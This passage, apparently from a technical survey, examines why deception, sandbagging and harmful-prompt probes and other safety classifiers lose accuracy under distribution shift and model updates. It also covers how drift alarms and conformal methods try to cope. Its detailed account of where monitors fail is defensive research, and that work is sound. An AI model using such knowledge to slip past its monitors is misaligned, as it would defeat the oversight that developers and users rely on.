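Even using the weights of a target-trained probe as a guide failed for sandbagging, where the resulting source-trained probe did worse than chance. This can happen when a component separates the classes in both domains but in opposite directions. If deceptive answers score high on it in S and low in T, the weight learned from S has the wrong sign for T, and the better the component separates the target classes, the more it lowers the probe's accuracy on T.

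Yoo and Skapars also tried a selection method that used no target data. For each of the 100 components, they showed the language model GPT-5-mini the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The highest rating was 6, which 19 components got in both runs.

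A probe restricted to those 19 components scored 0.881 on the reports, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search. On sandbagging it scored 0.662, closing only 25% of the gap. The judge gave a score of 6 to the contrast between denying something and supplying details, and a 3 to the contrast between medical leave language and project update language. These scores seem sensible, but the greedy search had chosen both components for two of the three targets. The experiments cover one model and one source dataset, so it is too early to say how often a judge's descriptions would identify the right directions.

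### Changing the activations with an instruction

Appending a short instruction to the prompt changes the activations. David and Fomin used a 29-token classification instruction to improve probes on unfamiliar datasets. The instruction can run on a temporary copy of the model's cached computation, so the user's answer stays the same.

Their geometric analysis offers a partial explanation. For each source of attacks, they subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for attacks. On Gemma-4-12B, the resulting directions were almost unrelated without an instruction, with an average cosine of 0.18, but the average rose to 0.90 with a classification instruction. A direction computed from all but one source separated the remaining source's attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.74 without the instruction and about 0.93 with it.

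This doesn't account for all of the benefit. On Gemma, adding any text, even an irrelevant fact about the ocean, raised transfer of the directions from 0.74 to about 0.93. But an irrelevant fact improved the trained probe by only 1.3 points, compared with 3.2 for an instruction to sort inputs into malicious and benign. On Llama-3.1-8B, the directions already transferred at 0.93 without any instruction, which left little to align, yet the trained probe gained 3.8 points, more than on Gemma.

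The instruction also helped probes that combine scores from many tokens. Across four such designs, three models and two layers per model, adding text improved AUROC in 110 of 120 comparisons. The wording mattered more when false alarms were limited to 1%. At that limit, asking Llama to choose between "malicious" and "benign" raised the share of attacks caught by 19.6 points, while asking it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B lowered that share by 8.4 points.

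### Does better source accuracy mean better target accuracy?

Without target labels, developers usually choose the probe with the best source accuracy. Choosing models this way often works in image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy, after applying Φ⁻¹ to both to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. A straight line fitted the results with an R² of 0.996 on a new test set built to resemble ImageNet and 0.984 on satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data usually moved it along the line.

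The lines mostly lay below equality, so models did lose accuracy, but by a predictable amount. A Gaussian example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in S the two classes are centred at μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A probe through the origin with weights w has accuracy Φ(w·μ/(σ‖w‖)). In T, the centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Then

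Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · (w·Δ/‖w‖).

The last factor is the cosine between the probe and a random direction. In d dimensions it is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 with 4,096 activations, so the points lie close to a line. If α/γ = 0.7, a source accuracy of 90% becomes about 82%, and 99% becomes about 95%. (This shift generally changes p(y|x), so it isn't a pure covariate shift.)

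The linear relationship between source and target accuracy can fail if the covariance changes shape. When Miller and colleagues added noise to a set of small photographs, R² was 0.44 for noise of equal strength in all directions and 0.93 for noise with the same covariance as the photographs. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50% to 95%.

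*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2024) proves a related result for covariate shift in linear models trained with a ridge penalty on Gaussian inputs, when the numbers of examples and features are both very large. Under these conditions, the learned weights are a multiple of the correct weights plus random noise. The sample size, penalty, training loss and amount of label noise affect only the proportions of the two.

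Let R be the share of inputs on which a model disagrees with the correct linear rule. For Gaussian inputs, tan(πR) is the ratio of noise to signal in the model's score. If T varies only in directions that S covers, the shift multiplies this ratio by a constant:

tan(πR_T) = √h · tan(πR_S).

Here h is the target's variance in an average covered direction, divided by its variance along the correct weights. With h = 4, a model with 5% error on S has 9.8% error on T, and a model with 10% error on S has 18.3% error on T. A model that does better on S therefore also does better on T. If T also varies in new directions, the models keep the same ranking, but even a model that is perfect on S makes some errors on T. For example, if a sixth of the variance of the correct score in T comes from new directions, that model's error on T is at least 13%.

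The guarantee holds for the error rate but not for the average logistic loss, so a developer should compare such models by error rate. The guarantee can also fail if the developer replaces the ridge penalty with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

Most importantly, this simple version cannot account for shortcuts, because it assumes that S varies equally in every direction it covers, which means that no feature is correlated with another. The format reader's accuracy on the source data comes from such a correlation.

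LeJeune and colleagues also note that models with different features follow different curves. This may be why cross-validation scores didn't predict which of Fomin's four language models would lose the most performance on new datasets.

### When better source accuracy makes things worse

The relation can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces one such reversal to models that memorise wrong labels. The features that determine the correct label can't explain a mistake in the labels, so a model that fits every training example has to use irrelevant features for the mislabelled ones. The effects of these features largely cancel on S, but they add up if a shift moves many of the features in the direction that lowers the score.

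Their theorem makes this precise for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in absolute value. The shift moves each of these features by a random amount with spread σ, and γ measures how strongly the average shift opposes the weights. If C is the highest score that any source input gets, and C is less than kτγ, then for an input with a positive score

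P(the shift makes the score negative) ≥ 1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)).

When τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, C = 2 and σ = 1, the guaranteed error on such inputs is 22% with 50 irrelevant features and 99% with 100. More training data can increase the error, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the team's simulations with 300 features and noisy labels, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

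The effect of a shift on a classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the shift's direction. A shift in a random direction would be nearly at right angles to the weights, as in the Gaussian example from Miller and colleagues, and would reduce accuracy only slightly. In the simulations, the reversal appeared only when the shift was within about 45 degrees of the direction that reduces accuracy most.

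The team also trained more than 400 models on real satellite photographs, but added label noise and a misleading link between region and label. Among models that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher source accuracy again had lower target accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker for models that did not fit every noisy label.

Other researchers have found exceptions without adding wrong labels. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) shows that choosing models by source performance can miss the ones that do best on T. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped pattern instead of a line when the training data contain a misleading correlation. These exceptions also affect estimates of target accuracy based on how often models agree, since *Agreement-on-the-Line*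 (2022) finds that agreement follows a line only where accuracy does.

The choice of regularisation can create the same conflict for probes. Alpman and Altun trained probes on one set of harmful and harmless requests and tested them on XSTest, using the same language model for both. As the training set grew, cross-validation on the source data selected weaker regularisation, and the AUROC of logistic regression on XSTest fell from 0.98 to 0.96. A probe that used the difference between the class averages, with nothing to tune, did not lose accuracy.

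A simpler probe sometimes transfers less well. When Alpman and Altun moved probes to other language models and tested them on an unfamiliar set of prompt injections, logistic regression scored 0.835 and the simpler difference-of-means probe scored 0.781.

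## Why can a classifier's ranking survive a shift while its threshold fails?

AUROC depends only on the order of a classifier's scores, but a deployed classifier compares each score with a fixed threshold. A shift can push many scores across that threshold without changing their order. It can also change the order, so that harmful inputs no longer score above harmless ones. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call the first failure threshold shift and the second ranking collapse. Moving the threshold fixes a threshold shift but not a ranking collapse, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

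### What a shift does to the scores

Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and those of harmful inputs follow the same distribution moved up by 3. A threshold of 2.33 passes 99% of the harmless inputs. Now let a shift turn each score s(x) into

a + b·s(x) + e(x),

where a and b are the same for every input, and e(x) is random noise that differs from one input to the next.

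| Change | False positives | True positives | AUROC | True positives after re-setting the threshold to 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 | 75% |
| All scores rise by 1 (a = 1) | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 | 75% |
| All scores fall by 1 (a = −1) | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 | 75% |
| All scores stretch (b = 1.5) | 6.0% | 93% | 0.983 | 75% |
| Noise with standard deviation 3 | 23% | 58% | 0.749 | 8% |

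The scores keep the same order for any value of a and any positive value of b, so AUROC stays the same in the first four rows. Only the noise lowers AUROC, and in that case a new threshold doesn't help much.

Strict thresholds are the most sensitive to a shift in scores. If scores rise by one standard deviation, the false-positive rate grows by a factor of about 5 for a target of 5%, 9 for a target of 1% and 18 for a target of 0.1%. The 0.1% target is realistic, because *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares classifiers at that refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

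### Rare harmful inputs

A classifier can become much less useful in deployment even if its error rates stay the same, because harmful inputs are usually rarer there than in the test set. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, precision is 99% when the classes are equally common and 8% when one input in a thousand is harmful. In the second case, the classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts in a million and raises 9,990 false alarms. If all scores then rise by one standard deviation, it catches 989 and raises about 92,000 false alarms, so precision drops to 1%, although AUROC is the same in all three cases.

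Evaluators can recalculate precision for a realistic share of harmful inputs. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring, does this for a share of 8%, where the same error rates would give 89% precision.

False alarms also add up when a monitor checks one task many times. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-positive rate per check becomes 40% per task after ten independent checks. Gao then tested probes on an AI agent that had just read a malicious instruction in a tool's output. The probes had to predict whether the agent would carry it out, over ten attempts at each task. Two of them had thresholds meant to give false alarms on 10% of tasks, and on the test data the rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at its 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the instruction.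 (Gao had planned for at least 40 such tasks and treats the sample as too small.)

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.92 can miss every harmful input when its threshold is set for a false positive rate below 8%. This happens if every harmful input scores above 92% of the harmless ones and below the other 8%.

### Harmless inputs from a new source

New kinds of harmless input can raise the false-positive rate on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's system, reports false positives on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and on 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. One probe from Kramár and colleagues flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of harmless long ones at the same threshold.

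Sometimes one threshold can't suit two kinds of harmless input. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a linear probe's threshold suited harmless prompts with alarming words, but the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. A stricter threshold would reduce those false alarms but cause the probe to miss more harmful prompts of every kind.

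A false-positive rate alone doesn't show whether the threshold or the ranking failed. GPQA questions may score higher than MMLU questions but still lower than harmful chemistry requests, or the classifier may be unable to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* supports the second explanation, because larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at equal robustness to attacks.

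### When the language model changes

A probe's inputs also change when a developer updates the underlying language model. The prompts and their correct labels stay the same, but each prompt produces different activations. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effect on thresholds in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then ran the same probe and threshold on the updated model. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

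The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | True positives | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | × 17.4 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | × 6.8 | 41.3% to 68.1% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
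| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | × 3.2 | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last stage of training | × 1.06 | 83.1% to 83.5% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

(The factors are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first is a little larger than 15.12/1.01.)

The last row is the most worrying for safety because the probe lost half of its detections while also raising fewer false alarms, so users would have had less reason to complain. It is the only such case, so it doesn't show how common these losses are. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first group of updates, most of which turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one. The second group was mostly updates to models that already followed instructions, but Shire and Kim also formatted its prompts differently, so they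 don't attribute the difference between the groups to the type of update. All the models have at most 9 billion parameters.

To explain the changes, Shire and Kim use a two-moment model. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same quantities afterwards. The model replaces each old score s with

μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new scores reach the old threshold. This is the earlier formula without the noise term. For Gaussian scores, a false-positive rate of 15% means that the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 2.33. A rise of 1.3 in the mean would have this effect, and so would a rise of 0.8 together with a spread about 1.5 times as large.

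Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second group before they scored it. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer, but many of these rates had hardly moved, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had moved, the model came that close in 77%, compared with 41% for a version that allowed only the mean to change. The model uses scores from after the update, so it can explain the change but not forecast it.

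The effect of an update to the language model also depends on the training data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on either general instructions or safety data. At the worst layer, the probe's false-positive rate was 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. Both moved the average harmless activation almost at right angles to the probe's weights, but the safety training moved it slightly towards the harmful side (a cosine of 0.041, compared with −0.001). If the activation moves far enough, even a small cosine can shift the scores. Each result comes from a single training run.

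### Re-setting the threshold

Resetting the threshold takes little work and no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model in the first group and chose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. On other harmless prompts, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. However, the stored prompts have to resemble the harmless inputs that the classifier receives in deployment.

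Setting the threshold also requires enough harmless examples. If a developer sets it at the highest of m harmless scores, the probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95^m. Gao points out that 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5% therefore requires at least 59 independent examples. A 1% target requires 299.

Re-setting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. On the worst-affected Mistral model, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after it, even with the re-set threshold. The ranking had become slightly worse among the highest scores, where a strict threshold lies, which barely affects AUROC.

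Some model updates damage the ranking more than others. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of safety probe on two models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the median AUROC by at most 0.006. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small add-on matrices, lowered it by 0.037 to 0.057, and 43% to 54% of the fine-tuned cases lost at least 0.05. Retraining the probes on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the activations still contained the information, but in a different direction. Shire and Kim found a median loss of only about 0.009 in their LoRA runs and can't explain the difference.

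Duan also repaired the probes without labels by fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. By Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But when Shire and Kim tried two such maps, one left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases, and the other did so in 13. A developer who repairs the ranking this way still has to check the threshold.

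### Simulated drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, found a much worse result when they simulated updates. They trained a logistic regression to detect toxic comments from the embeddings (one activation vector per comment) of two small Qwen models, with every embedding scaled to length 1. To simulate an update, they added random noise to the test embeddings and rescaled them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.028 in each coordinate reduced AUROC from between 0.85 and 0.90 to 0.50.

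The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. Logistic regression computes confidence from a score's distance from zero. Noise can push a score well past zero to the wrong side, so a developer gets little warning from average confidence.

Noise of 0.02 in each of the 896 coordinates has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. This turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees, not the roughly one degree that the paper describes.

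The size of the turn doesn't fully explain how much the ranking changes either. Tsatsos found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts turned by 30 to 35 degrees when developers trained models to imitate a stronger one, yet the AUROC of the old probes changed by at most 0.011. Independent noise damages the ranking more than a model update does because noise moves each input differently, like the term e(x), while an update applies the same new weights to every prompt. In Shire and Kim's data, most of the change in false positives came from a shift and stretch common to all the scores.

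The simulated noise is also equally strong in every direction. Embeddings of length 1 have an average variance of at most 1/896 per coordinate, or a standard deviation of 0.033. Noise of 0.028 is nearly that large, and it far exceeds the embeddings' own variation in directions where they hardly vary. This makes the covariance ratio κ very large, and a classifier that relies on those directions loses its signal.

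Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. They also report a collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding, which is hard to reconcile with their formulas. Adding a fixed vector changes every linear score by the same amount, so it should not change the ranking, apart from a small effect of rescaling.

### When the ranking collapses

Zhang and colleagues found a case in real data where the ranking collapsed. They studied models that take an image and a request together, because the danger can depend on the combination. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled. They trained linear probes on one of two public benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench, and tested them on the other, using four layers from each of two models.

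Thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate failed when the probes moved between benchmarks. The rate was between 55% and 79.5% when they moved from MSSBench to VSCBench, and between 1.7% and 13.6% in the other direction. Resetting each threshold using harmless examples from the new benchmark brought the rate back to about 5%.

Unlike in Shire and Kim's experiments, this didn't make the probes useful. They caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of harmful inputs, compared with 5% for random flagging. Even choosing thresholds with the test labels raised the range only to 6.9% to 14.8%. The AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.67, so the probes ranked inputs too poorly for any threshold to work well.

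Probes trained on the new benchmark itself caught 34% to 89%, but the upper figure is inflated because many MSSBench test items share a photograph with a training item. With no photograph shared between training and test items, these probes caught 30% to 41%, still at least twice as many as the transferred probes.

A likely reason for the collapse is that these probes read only the image. In both benchmarks the image largely determines the label, so a probe can do well by learning what that benchmark's unsafe photographs look like. If harm also depends on the request, the probability of harm given the image alone can differ between benchmarks, and the shift isn't a covariate shift for a probe that reads only the image. The models' activations did contain information about the combination of image and request. In a set that crossed safe and hazardous scenes with two kinds of request, only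 one combination in each group of four was unsafe. Probes that read the last token ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for one model and 93.0% for the other, while no rule based on the image or the text alone could exceed 50%.

### Which failure do the linear bounds cover?

The bounds for linear predictors mainly address ranking. If the average label is w*·x in both domains, the best possible ranking orders inputs by w*·x. A probe with weight error v can put two inputs in the wrong order only if their correct scores differ by no more than the sum of its two errors, |v·x| for each input. The wrong order lowers the chance of ranking a harmful input above a harmless one by the difference between the two inputs' probabilities of being harmful. Because the labels are +1 and −1, that difference is half the difference between the correct scores, so over random pairs the loss averages at most E_T|v·x|.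 If π is the share of harmful inputs in T, a random pair contains one harmful and one harmless input with probability 2π(1 − π). Dividing by this probability gives

loss of AUROC ≤ E_T|v·x| / (2π(1 − π)) ≤ √(κ × source squared excess) / (2π(1 − π)),

where the loss is relative to the best achievable AUROC on T. With κ = 10 and a source squared excess of 0.0001, the square root is 0.032. If the classes are equally common, the divisor is 0.5 and the limit is 0.06. If one input in a hundred is harmful, the divisor is 0.0198 and the limit is 1.6, which is vacuous.

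A classifier's false-positive rate can rise even when its excess risk stays low. Suppose 1% of plain prompts and 60% of borderline prompts are harmful in both S and T, and a classifier flags exactly the borderline ones. No classifier makes fewer mistakes, so its excess risk is zero in both domains. But if borderline prompts make up 2% of S and 20% of T, the share of harmless prompts it flags rises from 0.8% to 9.2%.

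Updating the model breaks the assumption that training and deployment use the same weights. If an update raises every score by a, the correct rule for the new activations has a constant that is lower by a. The old probe then has a target squared excess of a², even if it was perfect before the update. Running the old harmless prompts through the new model reveals this error, but κ and the old labelled activations do not.

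## Can accuracy in deployment be estimated or certified without new labels?

Unlabelled inputs are easy to collect because the classifier receives them in normal use. Methods that use them in place of labels produce three kinds of result. An alarm indicates that the data have changed, an estimate gives the classifier's approximate accuracy after the change, and a certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy but cannot always be issued. Stronger conclusions about accuracy require stronger assumptions about how S and T are related.

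### Drift alarms

The simplest alarm compares a classifier's recent scores with stored ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on four safety classifiers. The monitor stores scores for harmless reference prompts and keeps a window of the latest 100 or 200 scores. After each new prompt it computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

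D = max over s of |F_window(s) − F_reference(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. The alarm goes off when D passes a threshold that streams without a shift rarely reach.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, public jailbreaks or prompts in Singlish. All 800 runs raised an alarm at some point. Leong counts a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a parallel stream without a change raised no alarm. This happened in 86.8% of runs. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

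The alarm is delayed because D is roughly the share of harmful prompts in the window, if harmless prompts score near 0 and harmful ones near 1. With a threshold of 0.29, which Leong used in one experiment, an abrupt switch to harmful prompts sets off the alarm after about 30 of them. A small, steady share of harmful prompts may never set it off. In a simulation, this monitor detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of traffic came from the new source. A cumulative-sum monitor, which adds up small excesses over time, detected a shift when the new source made up 4% of traffic, but took about 930 prompts.

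An alarm doesn't measure lost accuracy. Most of the new prompts in Leong's streams were harmful, so a perfect classifier would also have given them high scores and set off the alarm. Conversely, the format reader's drop to chance accuracy would not set off an alarm, because its scores have the same distribution in S and T.

Harmless variety causes false alarms as well. Leong set a threshold on harmless prompts from one dataset, then ran the monitor on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample of the mixture brought it down to 2.6%. (For the cumulative-sum monitor, one run on mixed traffic gave false alarms on nearly every stream and another showed almost no change. Leong did not reconcile them.)

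Monitoring embeddings is more sensitive to shift than monitoring scores. In a smaller test, an embedding monitor detected all 120 shifts as soon as it had a full window of new prompts. But activations from two sources nearly always differ in some direction, and many of those differences don't affect the classifier's decisions.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy. Sandoval and Topcu prove this equality for each verdict separately, and stress that it holds only while the classifier is calibrated on current traffic.

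Covariate shift can break calibration even though p(y|x) stays the same. Calibration is preserved if the confidence is correct for every individual input, but ordinary calibration only requires it to be correct on average over all inputs with the same confidence, and a shift can change the mix of those inputs. In S, the format reader is right on 95% of prompts where content and format agree and 5% of prompts where they disagree, which averages to 94.1% over all prompts. It is therefore perfectly calibrated in S if it assigns 94.1% confidence to every prompt. In T its confidence is still 94.1%, but its accuracy is 50%.

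*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a confidence threshold instead of average confidence. The threshold is set so that the share of source inputs below it equals the classifier's source error. The share of target inputs below the same threshold is then the estimated target error. If the source error is 5% and 12% of target inputs fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy on T is 88%. The method doesn't require calibrated confidence, but it does require low confidence to be related to mistakes in the same way in both domains.

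In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten estimation methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted and true performance. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, nine of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7. Results on natural shifts were much less consistent. The method of Garg and colleagues exceeded 0.7 on 19 of the 29 datasets, and a method based on agreement between models did so on 20.

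| Dataset | Kind of shift | Garg and colleagues | Agreement between models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Demographic groups | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds | Unusual backgrounds | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Demographic groups | 0.05 | −0.53 |

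CivilComments is the closest of the 29 to a safety classifier's task, and both methods did well on it. Two other methods ranked its models in almost reverse order, with correlations of −0.78 and −0.85.

The methods did worst where models had learned a shortcut. In CelebA, a set of portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, and models classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. Yu and colleagues also tested subgroups without such a misleading correlation, and the methods worked there. This is a concern for estimating the accuracy of safety probes, because their training data contain many shortcuts.

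A high rank correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are close to the true accuracies. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still have a rank correlation of 1.

### Looking for the worst case

Disagreement discrepancy gives a pessimistic estimate instead of a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) introduced it in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. Suppose a developer wants to know the target error of a classifier h. A second classifier, the critic, is trained to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs, which requires no target labels. If the correct labelling rule departs from h no more sharply than the critic does, then

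R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + (disagreement with the critic in T − disagreement in S),

plus a margin for sampling error. The paper reports valid bounds across a wide range of benchmarks, and they are much tighter than the older distance bound, which considers every pair of classifiers instead of only pairs that include h.

In the two-feature example, the worst critic for the format reader is the content reader. They disagree on 1% of S and 50% of T, so the bound is 5.9% + 49% = 55%, close to the true error of 50%. For the content reader, the worst critic is the format reader, and the bound is 54% although the true error is 5%. Both bounds are high because the disagreement doesn't show which of the two is right. The method also needs more inputs than the critic has weights. With 4,096 activations and a few hundred inputs, a linear critic can agree with h on every source input and disagree on every target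 input, so the bound is vacuous.

Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, answer a neighbouring question: how much can the risk on S change when a developer replaces a model with one trained on shifted data? Their limit has four parts. Two are the gaps between each model's true risk and its training error, one is the difference between the two training errors, and one is the change in the new model's risk between T and S. Only the last concerns transfer. They bound it by

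|R_T(h) − R_S(h)| ≤ L × W(S, T),

where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the input moves, and W is the least average distance that inputs must move to turn S into T.

This bound ignores the direction of the shift. If T is a Gaussian source moved by 0.05 standard deviations in each of 4,096 coordinates, W is 3.2. For a probe with a weight vector of length 1, the logistic loss can then rise by up to 3.2 under the bound, while a probe that gives every input a 50% chance of being harmful has a loss of only 0.69.

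The inequality also requires p(y|x) to change gradually with x, an assumption missing from the proof. A classifier that flags nothing has L = 0, so the bound implies no change in its risk. But if the share of harmful inputs rises from 1% to 20%, so does its error.

*TRACE* may still be useful for ranking updates. Anjidani and colleagues used it to score 20 image models they had fine-tuned on sketches, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the harm to performance on the original photographs. At one cut-off for what counts as harmful, the scores separated harmful from harmless updates with an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.98 for a baseline that used only the models' confidence.

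### Weighted conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, say 90%. The developer takes labelled calibration examples that were not used for training and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to its correct label. The developer then chooses q so that about 90% of these scores are at most q. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at most q. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its set misses the correct label at most 10% of the time, however poor the classifier. A moderation system can act when the set contains exactly one label and ask a human reviewer otherwise.

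Under covariate shift, the weighted version computes q by counting each calibration example in proportion to its density ratio r(x), and it also gives the new input a weight. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that this preserves the guarantee if the ratios are correct.

The guarantee can hold without being useful. For the format reader, unweighted calibration in S produces sets with one label, and in T these are right only half of the time. With the correct weights, prompts whose content and format disagree make up half of the total weight, and the format reader is wrong on nearly all of them. This raises q until every set contains both labels, so the sets always include the correct label, but the system refers every prompt to a reviewer.

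Conformal risk control extends the idea to other losses. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, describe the standard rule. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as a setting λ makes the system more cautious. The developer picks the smallest λ for which

(total loss on the n calibration examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new input is then at most α. For example, to miss at most 5% of harmful prompts, a developer with 999 harmful calibration prompts chooses the least cautious threshold that misses no more than 49 of them. The guarantee weakens if the loss can both rise and fall as λ increases. With 100 candidate values of λ and 10,000 examples, the expected loss can exceed α by up to 1.8 percentage points.

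That guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can still produce a bad threshold. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, limit the probability of a bad threshold. They multiply each source example's loss by its density ratio r(x) and test whether the average could exceed α. An earlier method kept each source example with probability r(x)/B, where B is the largest ratio, and discarded the rest. In the two-feature example, discarding would leave about 200 of 10,000 prompts, while weighting keeps the equivalent of about 400. In tests on simulated fraud detection and on images, weighting missed fewer frauds and produced smaller label sets than discarding. The weighting method also requires correct ratios.

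### When the density ratios collapse

Leong tried weighted conformal prediction on the four safety classifiers. To estimate the ratio r(x), Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish source embeddings from target embeddings and used its odds. Leong kept the weights between 0.1 and 10 so that no example could dominate.

For three of the four classifiers, the logistic regression separated the two sets of embeddings perfectly. It assigned every calibration example to the source with certainty, so all 300 received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the method barely corrected for the shift. This was hard to notice because the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which normally means that the domains overlap well.

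Leong then reduced the embeddings to their 32 leading principal components before estimating the ratios. The table shows how often the label sets contained the correct label (the goal was 90%) when the new inputs were public jailbreak prompts.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted | After, weighted using 32 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 91% | 82.5% | 98.5% | – |
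| Text-Moderation | 88% | 79% | 81% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 54% | 56% | 88.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69% | 76.5% | 89.5% |

Leong reports that the reduction produced gains of 33 points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both models at 128.

These gains are weaker evidence than they look. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so no choice of weights could make the calibration data represent the class on which Leong measured the result. A larger q makes the sets bigger, which raises the share that contain the correct label even if the classifier has learned nothing about the new inputs. Leong did not measure how many sets contained both labels, so reaching 88.5% may have required sending most prompts to a reviewer.

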